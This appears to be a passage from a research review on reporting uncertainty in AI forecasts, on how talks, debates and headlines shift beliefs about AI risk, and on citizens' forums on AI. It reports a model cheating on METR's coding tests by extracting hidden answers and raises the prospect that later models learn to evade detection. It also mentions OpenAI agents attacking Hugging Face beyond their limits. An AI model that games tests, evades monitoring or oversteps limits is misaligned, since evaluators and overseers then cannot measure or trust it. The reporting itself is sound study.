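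The heading above these results in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050". Someone who reads only the heading will conclude that experts think AGI by 2050 is as likely as not. But the 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that the panel will never agree this century. To include it, we can multiply each of the later figures by 0.8:

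| Year | Chance by then, assuming agreement before 2100 | Chance by then, without that assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

On these figures, the chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40%, and it reaches 50% in the late 2050s if it rises evenly between 2050 and 2065. The statement "Experts expect AGI in 2050" is therefore misleading. Superforecasters also gave a median of 80%, but with a slightly earlier date of 2047, so they put the chance of AGI by then at about 40%.

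Multiplying medians gives only an approximation, because the person in the middle on one question may not be in the middle on the other. Imagine a panel of three:

| Expert | AGI before 2100 | By 2050, if before 2100 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 90% | 72% |
| B | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| C | 90% | 20% | 18% |

The medians of the first two columns are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the median of the experts' actual forecasts for 2050, in the last column, is 25%. The institute could avoid this discrepancy by multiplying each expert's two answers first and then taking the median.

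The forecast also depends on the panel agreeing that a system met the standard, which might take years, especially for the part about cost. A footnote in the same post describes the target differently, as AI that beats the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical tasks, which is harder than beating the 90th percentile. According to comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised an earlier report after a reader found an error involving a question about what a panel would believe.

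The range from 2039 to 2065 has a further limit, because it appears to show how unsure a typical expert is, and not how far the experts disagree. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that each of these accounted for roughly half of the variation in the panel's forecasts across all questions. If that holds for AGI dates, a range that covered both would be about 1.4 times as wide. (Variances add up, so twice the variance means the square root of two times the spread.)

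Comparing one forecaster with another is even harder. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* had to use guesses or extrapolation to convert forecasters' various ranges into ones that should contain the true date eight times in ten. In a similar comparison on the blog of FutureSearch, a forecasting company, the writer admits that it was "a bit of a stretch" to say that some of the forecasters shared a definition of AGI.

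Reports of a forecast should also say when it was made. In the same LEAP survey, the institute asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026. The experts' median was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, evaluators published a result of 3.1 hours for a new model. Forecasters also revise their AGI dates every few months. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the AI Futures Project's dates had moved slightly earlier since its previous update. A newspaper that quotes a spring forecast without its date may be giving readers a view that the forecasters have already dropped.

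The institute's critics include Good Judgment, a company that employs superforecasters and so has an interest in how their views are reported. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) complains that the institute's short post about an earlier LEAP survey lost the nuance of the full report. The AGI forecast has a similar weakness, because many people will see only the heading and miss the condition stated clearly in the text below it.

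### GPT-5.6 Sol: 11 hours or 270?

The AGI forecast is missing a condition that would be easy to add back. METR had a more basic problem when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, because the result depended on what counted as success.

METR measures a model's "50% time horizon", which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete half the time. As Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains, it set the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup, and calculated the time horizon in three ways:

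| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The interval in "11.3 hours (5–40)" allows only for the limited number of tasks and attempts. It takes the scoring rule as given, and changing that rule raises the estimate more than twentyfold. A reader who saw only this interval would not know that, and would reasonably think the true figure was very unlikely to be above 40 hours. The interval in the middle row is so wide, reaching more than five years of full-time work, because leaving out the cheating left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

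None of the rules is obviously right. A model that steals the answer has not shown that it can do the work, so counting the attempt as a success exaggerates its ability. Counting it as a failure may understate its ability, because the model might have solved the task honestly if it had tried. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. The headline of eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) states the most important point, that the score depends on the scoring rules, without citing any of the figures.

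METR still used other test results from OpenAI and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far beyond the best existing models and could not fully automate AI research. A journalist with room for one sentence could write, "GPT-5.6 Sol can do some coding jobs that take a skilled person several hours, but it cheated so often that its testers could not reliably say how much more it can do."

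A careful account would also mention who controlled the evidence, since confidence intervals can't express reservations about that. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR reports that this review did not lead it to change its conclusions, but warns the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

The same is true of METR's worry about future tests. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. If later models misbehave much less, METR could become more concerned, because those models might have learned to avoid detection. A clean test result would then be weaker evidence of safety than it looked, even with thousands of trials and a very narrow interval.

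### What happens to trust when people hear about uncertainty

Officials often leave out uncertainty because they fear that admitting it will make people trust them less. Van der Bles and colleagues tested whether it does in five experiments with 5,780 people. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about British unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only a figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Others also saw a range ("minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000") or a sentence saying that there was some uncertainty and the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". They all then rated how much they trusted the number and the people who wrote the report.

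The sentence lowered trust in the number by one point on a seven-point scale. The range lowered it by a fifth of a point, which could have been chance. In standard deviations, a measure of how much answers vary from person to person, the sentence's effect was 0.75 and the range's was 0.17. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

In the second experiment, the researchers halved and doubled the range, and changed "somewhat" to "slightly" or "a lot". This hardly affected how uncertain people thought the figure was, presumably because most readers didn't know what a normal margin of error for unemployment would be. In the third, they compared seven ways of expressing uncertainty in a news article. Adding "estimated" had no effect, because people did not take it as a sign of uncertainty. A central figure with a written range ("116,000 (range between 17,000 and 215,000)")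 made people see the uncertainty without significantly reducing their trust. Giving the same information with a plus-or-minus sign, or without the central figure, did reduce trust in the number.

The fourth experiment used a more divisive subject, migration from the European Union, and again only the explicit sentence significantly reduced trust in the number (by 0.42). In the fifth, the researchers worked with BBC News to show visitors to its website different versions of a real article in October 2019. One version gave the unemployment rate as 3.9%, and another as "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". Among the 1,531 readers who answered questions, those who saw the range noticed the uncertainty but trusted the figure and the statisticians just as much as those who saw only the single number.

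In the first months of the pandemic, Kerr and colleagues extended the work to 10,519 people in 12 countries. All read that about 17% of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care. Some also saw a range of 10% to 34%, and others saw a sentence about uncertainty. The table compares the results with those of van der Bles and colleagues, in standard deviations. "None" means no statistically significant change.

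| Experiment | Addition | Trust in the number | Trust in the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Bles and colleagues, four online experiments combined (4,249 people) | Range | −0.15 | None |
| | Sentence | −0.55 | −0.21 |
| Van der Bles and colleagues, BBC News (1,531) | Range | None | None |
| Kerr and colleagues, 12 countries (10,519) | Range | −0.11 | None |
| | Sentence | −0.19 | −0.09 |
| Kerr and colleagues, Britain (2,309) | Range | None | None |
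| | Sentence | −0.25 | None |

The British study in the last two rows is the most relevant to AI, because half the participants read a forecast. It said that about 591 people a day would die of Covid-19 in the coming week, while the other half read that about 555 a day had died in the past week. People thought the forecast was less certain but trusted it no less, and adding a range made no difference to trust in either case. However, the range did not make people feel any less certain than the figure alone did. Some of them may have overlooked the range, in which case the researchers kept their trust without informing them of the uncertainty.

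The forecast's range was also wider than the past week's, which complicates the comparison. An earlier version of the paper, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues' *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics on public trust* (2021), describes a further study of 2,250 British adults that used the same figures for the present and the future, including climate predictions for 2050. Numerical ranges again had little effect on trust.

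### What happens when the evidence is weak or the forecast fails

A label that rates the evidence has a clearer downside. Schneider, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *The effects of quality of evidence communication on perception of public health*, showed 2,140 Americans a chart of how well eye protection prevented the spread of Covid-19. Some versions described the evidence as high quality and others as low quality. Among the 949 people in the first experiment, those who saw "low" trusted the information 0.39 standard deviations less than those who saw "high". They also thought eye protection was less effective (by 0.27) and were less inclined to wear it (by 0.18).

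People who saw no label responded much like people who had read that the evidence was high quality, while the "low" label reduced trust by 0.25. So people assume that the evidence is good if nobody mentions its quality. This should worry anyone who publishes a probability of extinction without saying how good the evidence is. A label would reduce trust in the forecaster somewhat, but forecasters should be willing to lose trust that people gave only because they assumed the evidence was better.

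Admitting uncertainty may also help later. In December 2020, Stedtnitz, Szewach and Johns asked 2,165 British adults to imagine being offered a new Covid-19 vaccine (*Public reactions to communication of uncertainty*). Participants read an estimate of either its effectiveness or its safety, which came alone, with a range, or with a range and an explanation of why an exact figure was impossible. The range did not make people less willing to have the vaccine. The only negative effect was that people who also read the explanation, which mentioned side effects that might appear later, rated the vaccine 0.16 points less safe on a seven-point scale.

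Later, participants read that the vaccine had done worse than the estimate, with a result at the bad end of the range. Those who had seen the range were more likely to say they had expected this. In the effectiveness group, they also remained more willing to have the vaccine than people who had seen only the estimate. In the safety group, the difference was not quite significant. Participants in that group had learned that serious side effects affected six people in 10,000 rather than two, and many may have thought both risks negligible.

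These benefits were modest, since the bad news reduced willingness by only 0.14 points on average. The participants were also unusually keen on vaccines. But the result gives AI forecasters, who often revise their dates, a practical reason to publish ranges. Someone who has heard "probably between 2039 and 2065" will be less surprised by a new estimate of 2045 than someone who has heard "2050". The range has to reflect the real uncertainty, though. If METR had published only its interval of 5 to 40 hours and later settled on 71, the interval would have damaged its credibility.

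### Why the results differ

Other studies have found that stating uncertainty reduces trust, and some have found that it increases trust. Kerr and colleagues mention an American experiment in which people who saw a range for future Covid-19 deaths trusted scientists less than people who saw a single number. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review of earlier research, describes a group of studies in which 25% to 49% of participants took ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, and 8% to 20% took them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence.

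Stedtnitz and colleagues attribute much of the inconsistency in the findings to three differences between studies. Researchers have tested different reasons for uncertainty, and people react worst when the reason is that experts disagree. They have also expressed the uncertainty in different ways, and putting it in words usually does more harm than putting it in numbers. They have measured different results, such as trust in the number, trust in the source, trust in science generally, or willingness to act. A range can easily make people trust a number slightly less without changing their opinion of the scientist, which seems sensible.

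Dries and colleagues also studied the role of readers' own beliefs. In 2023, they asked 601 Americans how safe they thought Covid-19 vaccines were. The participants then read either that there was a link between some of the vaccines and Bell's palsy, a paralysis of the face, or that there was none. Some also read that the finding was uncertain, and why. A second study, with 1,001 people in 2024, used the same design but asked whether hurricanes had become more frequent in the United States since 1900.

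When the text did not mention uncertainty, people strongly preferred evidence that agreed with them. Agreement predicted trust in the information with a strength of 0.58 in the first study and 0.50 in the second, where 1 would be a perfect relationship. When the text mentioned uncertainty, these figures fell to about 0.24 and 0.10. Mentioning uncertainty made people who agreed with the finding trust it less and people who disagreed trust it more. These changes largely cancelled out, so the average effect on trust in the information was almost zero.

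In the first study, the pattern was clear only among people who read that there was no link, perhaps because too few people with strong views read the other version. Van der Bles and colleagues had looked for a similar effect in their migration experiment and found none. Dries and colleagues suggest that the messages in that experiment were not controversial enough to produce one. Dries and colleagues used words rather than numbers in their own messages, so their results don't show that a numerical range would work the same way.

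People's beliefs did not always follow their trust. In the first study, people who thought vaccines were safe and read that there was no link to Bell's palsy trusted the message less when it expressed uncertainty, yet that version left them more inclined to believe in a link. An evaluator who reports that a model passed a safety test should probably expect something similar. Mentioning the test's weaknesses may make AI's critics more willing to listen, but it may also make supporters less trusting and less sure that the model is safe.

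### How much of this applies to AI

The advice on format probably applies best to AI. There is no obvious reason why the word "estimated" should tell people more in an AI forecast than in an unemployment figure, or why they should find a plus-or-minus sign more approachable there. The weaker effect of ranges also held for topics as different as tigers and hospital care, and it varied little between most of the 12 countries.

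Ranges for AI may not be as harmless. The ranges in the experiments came from data, while a range of AGI dates comes from people's judgement, and readers who realise this may trust it less. Ranges for AI can also be far wider. In the unemployment article, the top of the range was about 13 times the bottom, but the top of METR's range for its 71-hour estimate is nearly 900 times the bottom. People barely noticed when van der Bles and colleagues doubled a range, so readers may need a sentence such as "this range is too wide to be much use". BBC readers, who rated the trustworthiness of the government's statisticians at 5.3 out of 7, may also have given them the benefit of the doubt. Many people would not do the same for an AI company that reports on its own product.

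Disagreement among experts is the biggest obstacle, because it accounts for much of the uncertainty about AI and is the kind of uncertainty people dislike most. Dries and colleagues cite an experiment in which scientific disagreement about vaccines pushed supporters and opponents further apart. Someone who has to tell an audience that one expert says 1% and another says 50% therefore can't take reassurance from the findings on ranges. But hiding the disagreement would be worse, because the audience will see those experts contradict each other on television. It is probably better to say early on that they disagree and about what.

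An experiment could test this directly by giving people the LEAP forecast as a single date, as a range, with a description of the disagreement, and with a rating of the evidence. Researchers should measure whether people understood the forecast as well as whether they trusted it, because a version that everyone trusts but most people misunderstand would be a failure.

### A statement for a general audience

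The following statement applies these findings to the AGI forecast:

> In the spring of 2026, a research institute asked a panel of experts when AI will outperform most professionals at almost all the work in every mainly non-physical occupation. Their answers suggest roughly a 40% chance that this will happen by 2050 (20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065) and a 20% chance that it will not happen this century. Some experts expect it much earlier or later than these figures suggest. The evidence is weak, and because nobody has built such a system, the figures are judgements rather than measurements. They may change within months as new AI systems appear. The figures do not show whether such AI would be safe or good for society.

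The statement gives a central date, other dates around it, and the chance that AGI never arrives. It mentions the disagreement and the weak evidence separately because readers could not infer either from the percentages. Saying "The evidence is weak" will probably reduce people's trust in the figures, as the "low quality" label did, and that is appropriate. The next sentences give the reason so that the warning doesn't sound evasive.

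It also leaves out that the panel forecast when most of its members would agree that AGI existed, that the 40% comes from multiplying medians, and that the definition included a limit on cost. These details belong in a note for readers who want them. A speaker reading the statement aloud could drop the figures for 2039 and 2065, but not the 20% chance that AGI won't arrive this century.

Anyone who writes such a statement should first ask a few people to repeat it in their own words. If they leave out the uncertainty and answer "AI will take over in 2050", the statement needs rewriting. *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults’ Understanding* describes a trial that shows how much such testing can matter. Of the people who read the official instructions for a home Covid-19 test, 33% failed to quarantine when they should have, compared with 14% of those who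 read a version that researchers had carefully tested beforehand.

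## What talks, debates and media messages do to beliefs about AI risk

A talk or a few headlines about AI risk can change people's beliefs within an hour, but the change is usually small, and researchers have rarely checked whether people understand the subject better afterwards. The experiments on uncertainty tested how to word a figure. Most people, however, hear about AI risk from someone arguing a case, and they listen for minutes, while members of a citizens' assembly spend days on the subject.

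### How a short message can change a belief

A message can give people an argument that is new to them, such as the idea that a system pursuing almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off. It can also make a danger easier to imagine. People tend to judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic, so a vivid story can raise someone's estimate of the risk without adding much evidence.

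People also notice who else is worried. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) cites election research from the 1940s which found that conversations with respected members of the community were the main influence on how people voted. Spending an hour on a subject can make people feel that they understand it, whether or not they do, and daily use of chatbots seems to have the same effect.

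Any of these could produce the same rise in a survey. To tell them apart, researchers would have to ask people to explain the arguments on both sides and compare their answers with those of people who had heard something else.

### An hour at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares gave a public talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, using objections he had collected from colleagues and people who work on AI safety. One objection was that language models learn from human writing, so they may be better than earlier kinds of AI at interpreting what people want. The audience asked questions for about the last 13 minutes.

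About 180 people attended. Of these, 129 filled in a survey beforehand and 113 filled in the same survey afterwards. Kestin and Soares could match the before and after responses of 89 people. The main question was how likely AI would be to cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven probability ranges, such as 40–60%.

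The median answer moved up one range, from 40–60% to 60–80%, which Kestin and Soares report as a rise from 50% to 70%. This overstates the change, because the median could only move by a whole range. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 gave a higher one and 6 gave a lower one.

People who knew less about the subject moved more:

| How much they had heard of the arguments before | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change (percentage points) |
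|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing at all | 1 | 1 | 0 | Not given |
| A little | 15 | 9 | 0 | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 3 | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 1 | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 2 | −4 |

Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to appreciate the objections. That is possible, but only two experts changed their answers.

People also became more confident in their estimates. Average confidence rose from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, and by 0.80 among those who had heard only a little before. The share who were "very" or "completely" confident rose from 17% to 28%. People whose estimates rose also tended to gain confidence, which Kestin and Soares take as a sign that they had updated their beliefs and saw the matter more clearly. But people can also feel that they see an issue more clearly after hearing one side argued well. The survey did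 not test knowledge, so it is unknown how many of the newcomers could have explained Kestin's point about language models afterward.

In the same study, familiarity with the arguments had no significant relationship with the estimates people gave before the talk. This makes the newcomers' rise harder to interpret, because if hearing the arguments generally raises people's estimates, those who already knew them should have arrived with higher estimates than the newcomers. After the talk, the people who had known least tended to give the highest estimates. The newcomers may have been unusually worried to begin with, or the effect of a first encounter may wear off. A second survey a month later would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

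The familiarity question appeared only in the second survey, so someone who had just heard many surprising things might have decided that they had known only "a little" before. That alone would create some of the pattern in the table.

### Who was in the room

Most of the audience had chosen to attend a talk with "Everyone Dies" in the title. Before the talk, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and afterwards 96% did. By comparison, 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with the same sentence in a July 2023 YouGov poll, as did about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024. The audience's answers are therefore weak evidence of how sceptics or uninterested people would respond to the talk. Another 40 people answered the first survey but could not be matched to a second. If some of them left early because the talk had not impressed them, the results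 from the other 89 would overstate its effect.

The study had no control group, but this matters less than it would in a study lasting months, because little else is likely to have changed anyone's mind about AI during that hour. Still, even in an anonymous poll, people may have felt some pressure to give a higher number after listening to a speaker predict extinction for an hour. Asking the same questions before and after a talk on some other book would have shown how much people's answers drift anyway.

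Soares was the only speaker arguing for a position, and he co-wrote the paper that measured how people responded to his argument. He probably could not have altered the answers they typed into their phones. His involvement matters more for interpreting those answers, because calling a rise "belief updating" suggests that people learned something.

### What 3,734 to 1 means

Kestin and Soares report a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 in favour of an upward shift. A likelihood ratio is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another. Here the null hypothesis is that people who change their answer are as likely to go down as up, like a tossed coin. The rival hypothesis is that their chance of going up is exactly the share that did, which was 29 out of 35, or about 83%. The calculation is:

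(29/35)²⁹ × (6/35)⁶ ÷ (1/2)³⁵ ≈ 3,734

This method compares the null hypothesis with one chosen after seeing the data, which can never fit worse than the null and nearly always fits better. Two of the ten experts changed their answers, both downwards. The best-fitting hypothesis is that every expert who changes goes down, which gives this result a probability of 1. The null hypothesis, that each change is equally likely to go up or down, gives it a probability of 1/4, so the ratio is 4 to 1. But nobody would have proposed the best-fitting hypothesis in advance.

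A fairer comparison does not assume that we knew the 83% beforehand. Suppose that every upward share from 0% to 100% seemed equally plausible before the talk (statisticians call this a uniform prior). We can then average the probability of the data over all those shares:

(29! × 6! ÷ 36!) ÷ (1/2)³⁵ ≈ 588

This reduces the ratio from 3,734 to 588, which is still strong evidence that people who changed their answers were more likely to raise them than lower them. Neither ratio shows why they did so or whether they were better informed afterwards, because a misleading lecture that led 29 people to raise their answers and 6 to lower them would produce the same ratios.

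### With an opponent on stage

Soares took questions but did not debate an opponent. In June 2023, the Canadian series Munk Debates had held a debate on the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark spoke for it, and Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell spoke against. Support for the motion fell from 67% to 64%, which Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records as a win for the sceptics.

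The vote is too unreliable to show that the sceptics persuaded anyone. Von Wendt (2023) reports in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* that the voting system apparently broke down at the end, so the organisers had to collect votes by email. Nobody outside the organising team knows how many people replied. Von Wendt, who openly sides with Bengio and Tegmark, first saw a figure of 61%, which the organisers later corrected.

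At the start, 92% of the audience said they were willing to change their minds. Support then fell by 3 points, which Munk Debates (2023) misread as only 3% of the audience changing their minds. Support would also have fallen by 3 points if 10% had switched to the sceptics and 7% had switched the other way. The Munk vote did not match each person's two answers, as the Harvard survey did, so it could not show how many people switched in each direction.

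The Munk figures also add up to 100% without an undecided category. At another live debate, on whether to distrust the promises of AI, 29% of voters were undecided at the start, according to VICE's *How to turn people cynical about artificial intelligence*. If organisers leave out that option, some guesses will be counted as firm opinions.

Von Wendt suggests that the sceptics may have succeeded because LeCun looked like the moderate on the stage, though he calls this explanation highly speculative. Bengio and Tegmark agreed on almost everything, while Mitchell dismissed the risk and LeCun accepted that very capable AI was possible but expected people to build it safely. If he is right, one thing the audience took from the debate was an impression of where the middle ground lay, which depended on whom the organisers had invited.

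### Reading about catastrophe

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms, for example by saying that it "thinks", changes readers' views of it. It made hardly any difference among 718 American readers. To check that reading could change people's views at all, they also gave 97 people a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three articles about catastrophic and other severe risks from AI.

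These readers had a clearly worse view of AI's effect on society after reading the packet. The Bayes factor was 147,324, meaning that their answers were that many times more probable if the packet had an effect than if it had none. A Bayes factor averages over effects of different sizes, as the figure of 588 averages over different upward shares, so it doesn't depend on picking the best-fitting effect after seeing the answers.

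Readers also became less confident that testing can make AI safe, with a Bayes factor of 37. This result is less certain than that figure suggests, because the questions about testing after the packet were different from those before it, and everyone got them in the same order. The second set may itself have led to more pessimistic answers. The questions about losing control of AI had the same flaw, and their result was inconclusive. Views on whether AI would replace human workers barely changed. So the packet made people think worse of AI in general, but there is no clear evidence that it made them more worried about losing control of it.

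Hou and colleagues compared the Doomsday readers only with their own earlier answers, although the readers of the other packets could have served as a control group. They also report strong evidence that Doomsday readers began to write about chatbots in more human terms, but the Bayes factor was only 2.7, and elsewhere in the paper they call a factor of 2.9 weak.

Experts seem harder to persuade. The texts that Field gave to small groups of AI researchers had no clear effect. This is consistent with the Harvard results, where people who already knew the arguments changed their answers least.

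### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Some critics object to warnings about AI risk even if the warnings persuade people. In 2023, the editors of *Nature* told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" and wrote that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive", as *Big bang, low bar* recounts. Mitchell made a similar argument in the Munk debate. On this view, people have limited attention, so focusing on extinction leaves less of it for biased software or faked pornography.

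*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, run between February and June 2024. One group saw five headlines about AI as an existential threat, each with a short introduction. A second group saw headlines about AI's present harms, a third saw headlines about its benefits, and a control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they differed in content but not in tone.

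The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If the critics were right, the headlines should also have lowered ratings of present harms. The table shows the change compared with the control group.

| Rating of present harms | First measured | Repeated in Study 3 |
|---|---|---|
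| AI's capability of causing them (1–5) | +0.18 (Study 1) | +0.12 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1–10) | +0.36 (Study 2) | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happened (1–10) | −0.42 (Study 2) | +0.11 |

Five of the six figures are positive, the opposite of what distraction would produce. The exception is the fall of 0.42 in how serious people thought the impact would be. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests some will look significant by chance, so they applied a stricter standard. The fall narrowly missed it (an adjusted p-value of 0.051, against the usual limit of 0.05) and did not reappear in the larger third study. Of the figures in the table, only the rise of 0.18 met the standard.

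This is good evidence that a few headlines about extinction do not make people care less about present harms. Even people who had just read them still thought AI more likely to cause present harms than a catastrophe. But people could rate both dangers highly. Distraction would be easier to detect if they had to choose between the two, for instance by deciding which of two petitions to sign or which charity to support. Years of news coverage could also have a different effect from five headlines.

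The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes too far in concluding that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". Critics were often talking about institutions, and a regulator has a fixed number of staff even if the public can worry about everything at once. The research review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open whether talk of extinction affects funding and regulators' attention. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* cites a warning from Britain's House of Lords that apocalyptic fears must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues. It also objects that talk of existential risk draws investment into the digital economy at the expense of poorer countries.

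People who defend talking about existential risk question whether it fuels hype and investment or distracts from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT attracted the investment, which then led to more concern about existential risk. Even if the talk did bring in money, critics would still have to show that the money drew attention away from present harms.

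Another reply is that the two kinds of harm are connected. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the damage today's AI does to society could make other existential risks worse. If so, some work on present harms also reduces existential risk, though this does not help a regulator choosing between unrelated projects. Researchers could test the institutional claim by comparing budgets and staff time before and after a government took up catastrophic risks, but experiments on newspaper readers cannot settle it.

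### Which messages campaigners prefer

Campaigners who want the public to act on AI risk have a practical reason to avoid talking about extinction. In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 short messages on six themes with 1,063 Americans. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four of the messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk came last overall and ranked no higher than fourth of the six themes in any age group.

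Trippenbach and colleagues measured which messages people prefer, not which ones change their beliefs. Someone can find a warning about jobs more compelling than one about extinction and still raise their estimate of extinction risk after reading the second. Participants also didn't have to act on the messages by signing a petition or calling a politician. Each theme had only three messages, and one unpopular message about an AI therapist lowered the average for mental health. The researchers work for advocacy and campaign organisations, so they were looking for messages that mobilise people.

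They explain the result by saying that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to relate to dangers nobody has experienced. Their experiment did not test these explanations. The last explanation fits the events of the following summer, when an incident gave people something concrete to picture.

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which American conservatives and liberals rated a script about AI risk. The July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, the researchers replaced the warnings with the story of OpenAI's agents attacking Hugging Face, which most participants had not heard of. They report that the story had a "sizable persuasive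 effect" and that many participants were horrified.

The comparison suggests that describing an event persuades some people better than citing a famous name, but the evidence is weak. Engagious gives no figures, there was no control group, and the researchers changed other parts of the script at the same time, for example by admitting that the danger sounded like science fiction. They had also set out to find arguments that would win support for regulation. A persuasive story may still lead people to the wrong conclusion. The attack is evidence that AI agents can get past the limits people set for them, but it is much weaker evidence about whether AI will cause human extinction.

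In the July round, participants supported specific rules, such as a duty to report incidents, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. So campaigners may not need to convince people that extinction is likely before asking them to support safety rules.

### Films and stories

After hearing about Hugging Face, participants in the August groups brought up *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator* and episodes of *Star Trek*. Such stories help people imagine losing control of a machine, but they can also leave them thinking that the danger is a robot with a gun. Experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* worried that popular stories distract people from what AI can currently do. One said that a risk that is easy to tell a story about is not necessarily the greatest one.

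Films have drawn attention to other issues and moved people to act. Trippenbach and colleagues cite studies of *The Day After*, a 1983 drama about nuclear war, and *An Inconvenient Truth*, a 2006 documentary about climate change. The closest equivalent for AI is *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, a documentary by Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell about a father-to-be who tries to work out what AI will mean for his child. Focus Features lists its release date as 27 March 2026 (*The AI Doc*, 2026). Nobody appears to have published a survey of its audiences before and after they saw it. Such a survey would be easy to run at a screening followed by a panel discussion, like the one described in Dartmouth's *AI's Future Depends on Today's Choices* (2026).

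Stories can also widen the range of dangers people think of. In *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025), researchers asked people what harm AI might do in medicine and sorted the answers into 17 types. In the control group, 79% of the answers were about worse health, loss of services or breaches of privacy. People who had read speculative stories gave more varied answers, and those who had also discussed the stories gave the most varied. Shannon entropy, a measure of variety, was 2.3 for the control group, 2.9 for the readers and 3.7 for those who also discussed the stories, equivalent to an even spread over about 5, 8 and 13 types of harm. Only people in the discussions mentioned harm to culture or political life.

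## How a citizens' forum on AI is run

The organisers of a citizens' forum make many of the decisions that shape its result before any citizen speaks. They choose the question, the participants and the experts, and afterwards they often write the report. It matters a great deal whether they steered the citizens, because a forum's recommendations carry authority as the citizens' own views, whereas people at a talk on AI risk know whose opinion they are hearing.

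Forums of this kind are common. According to DemocracyNext's *Assembling an Assembly Guide*, the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, counted 733 processes held between 1986 and October 2023 in which a representative group of citizens deliberated. Similar forums may be called "panels" or "assemblies" depending on the country.

In November 2025, EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, and the University of Geneva held a citizens' assembly on AI for French-speaking Switzerland. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes how 40 residents met for four days and produced 20 proposals, although the English version lists only 19. Demoscan, an association that specialises in such forums, designed the process and ran the discussions. EPFL's AI Center and a Swiss foundation paid for it.

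### Setting the question

The sponsor usually sets the question, and the wording can rule out some answers. In 2024, IPPOSI, an Irish body that brings together patient groups, scientists and industry, asked a jury of 24 people whether Ireland should increase the use of AI in health care, according to Saintraint's *IPPOSI Citizens' Jury on AI in Healthcare* (2025). Jurors could answer no. A year earlier, the European Commission had asked 150 citizens what should guide "the development of desirable and fair virtual worlds". Anyone who thought the European Union should leave virtual worlds alone could not say so without rejecting the question.

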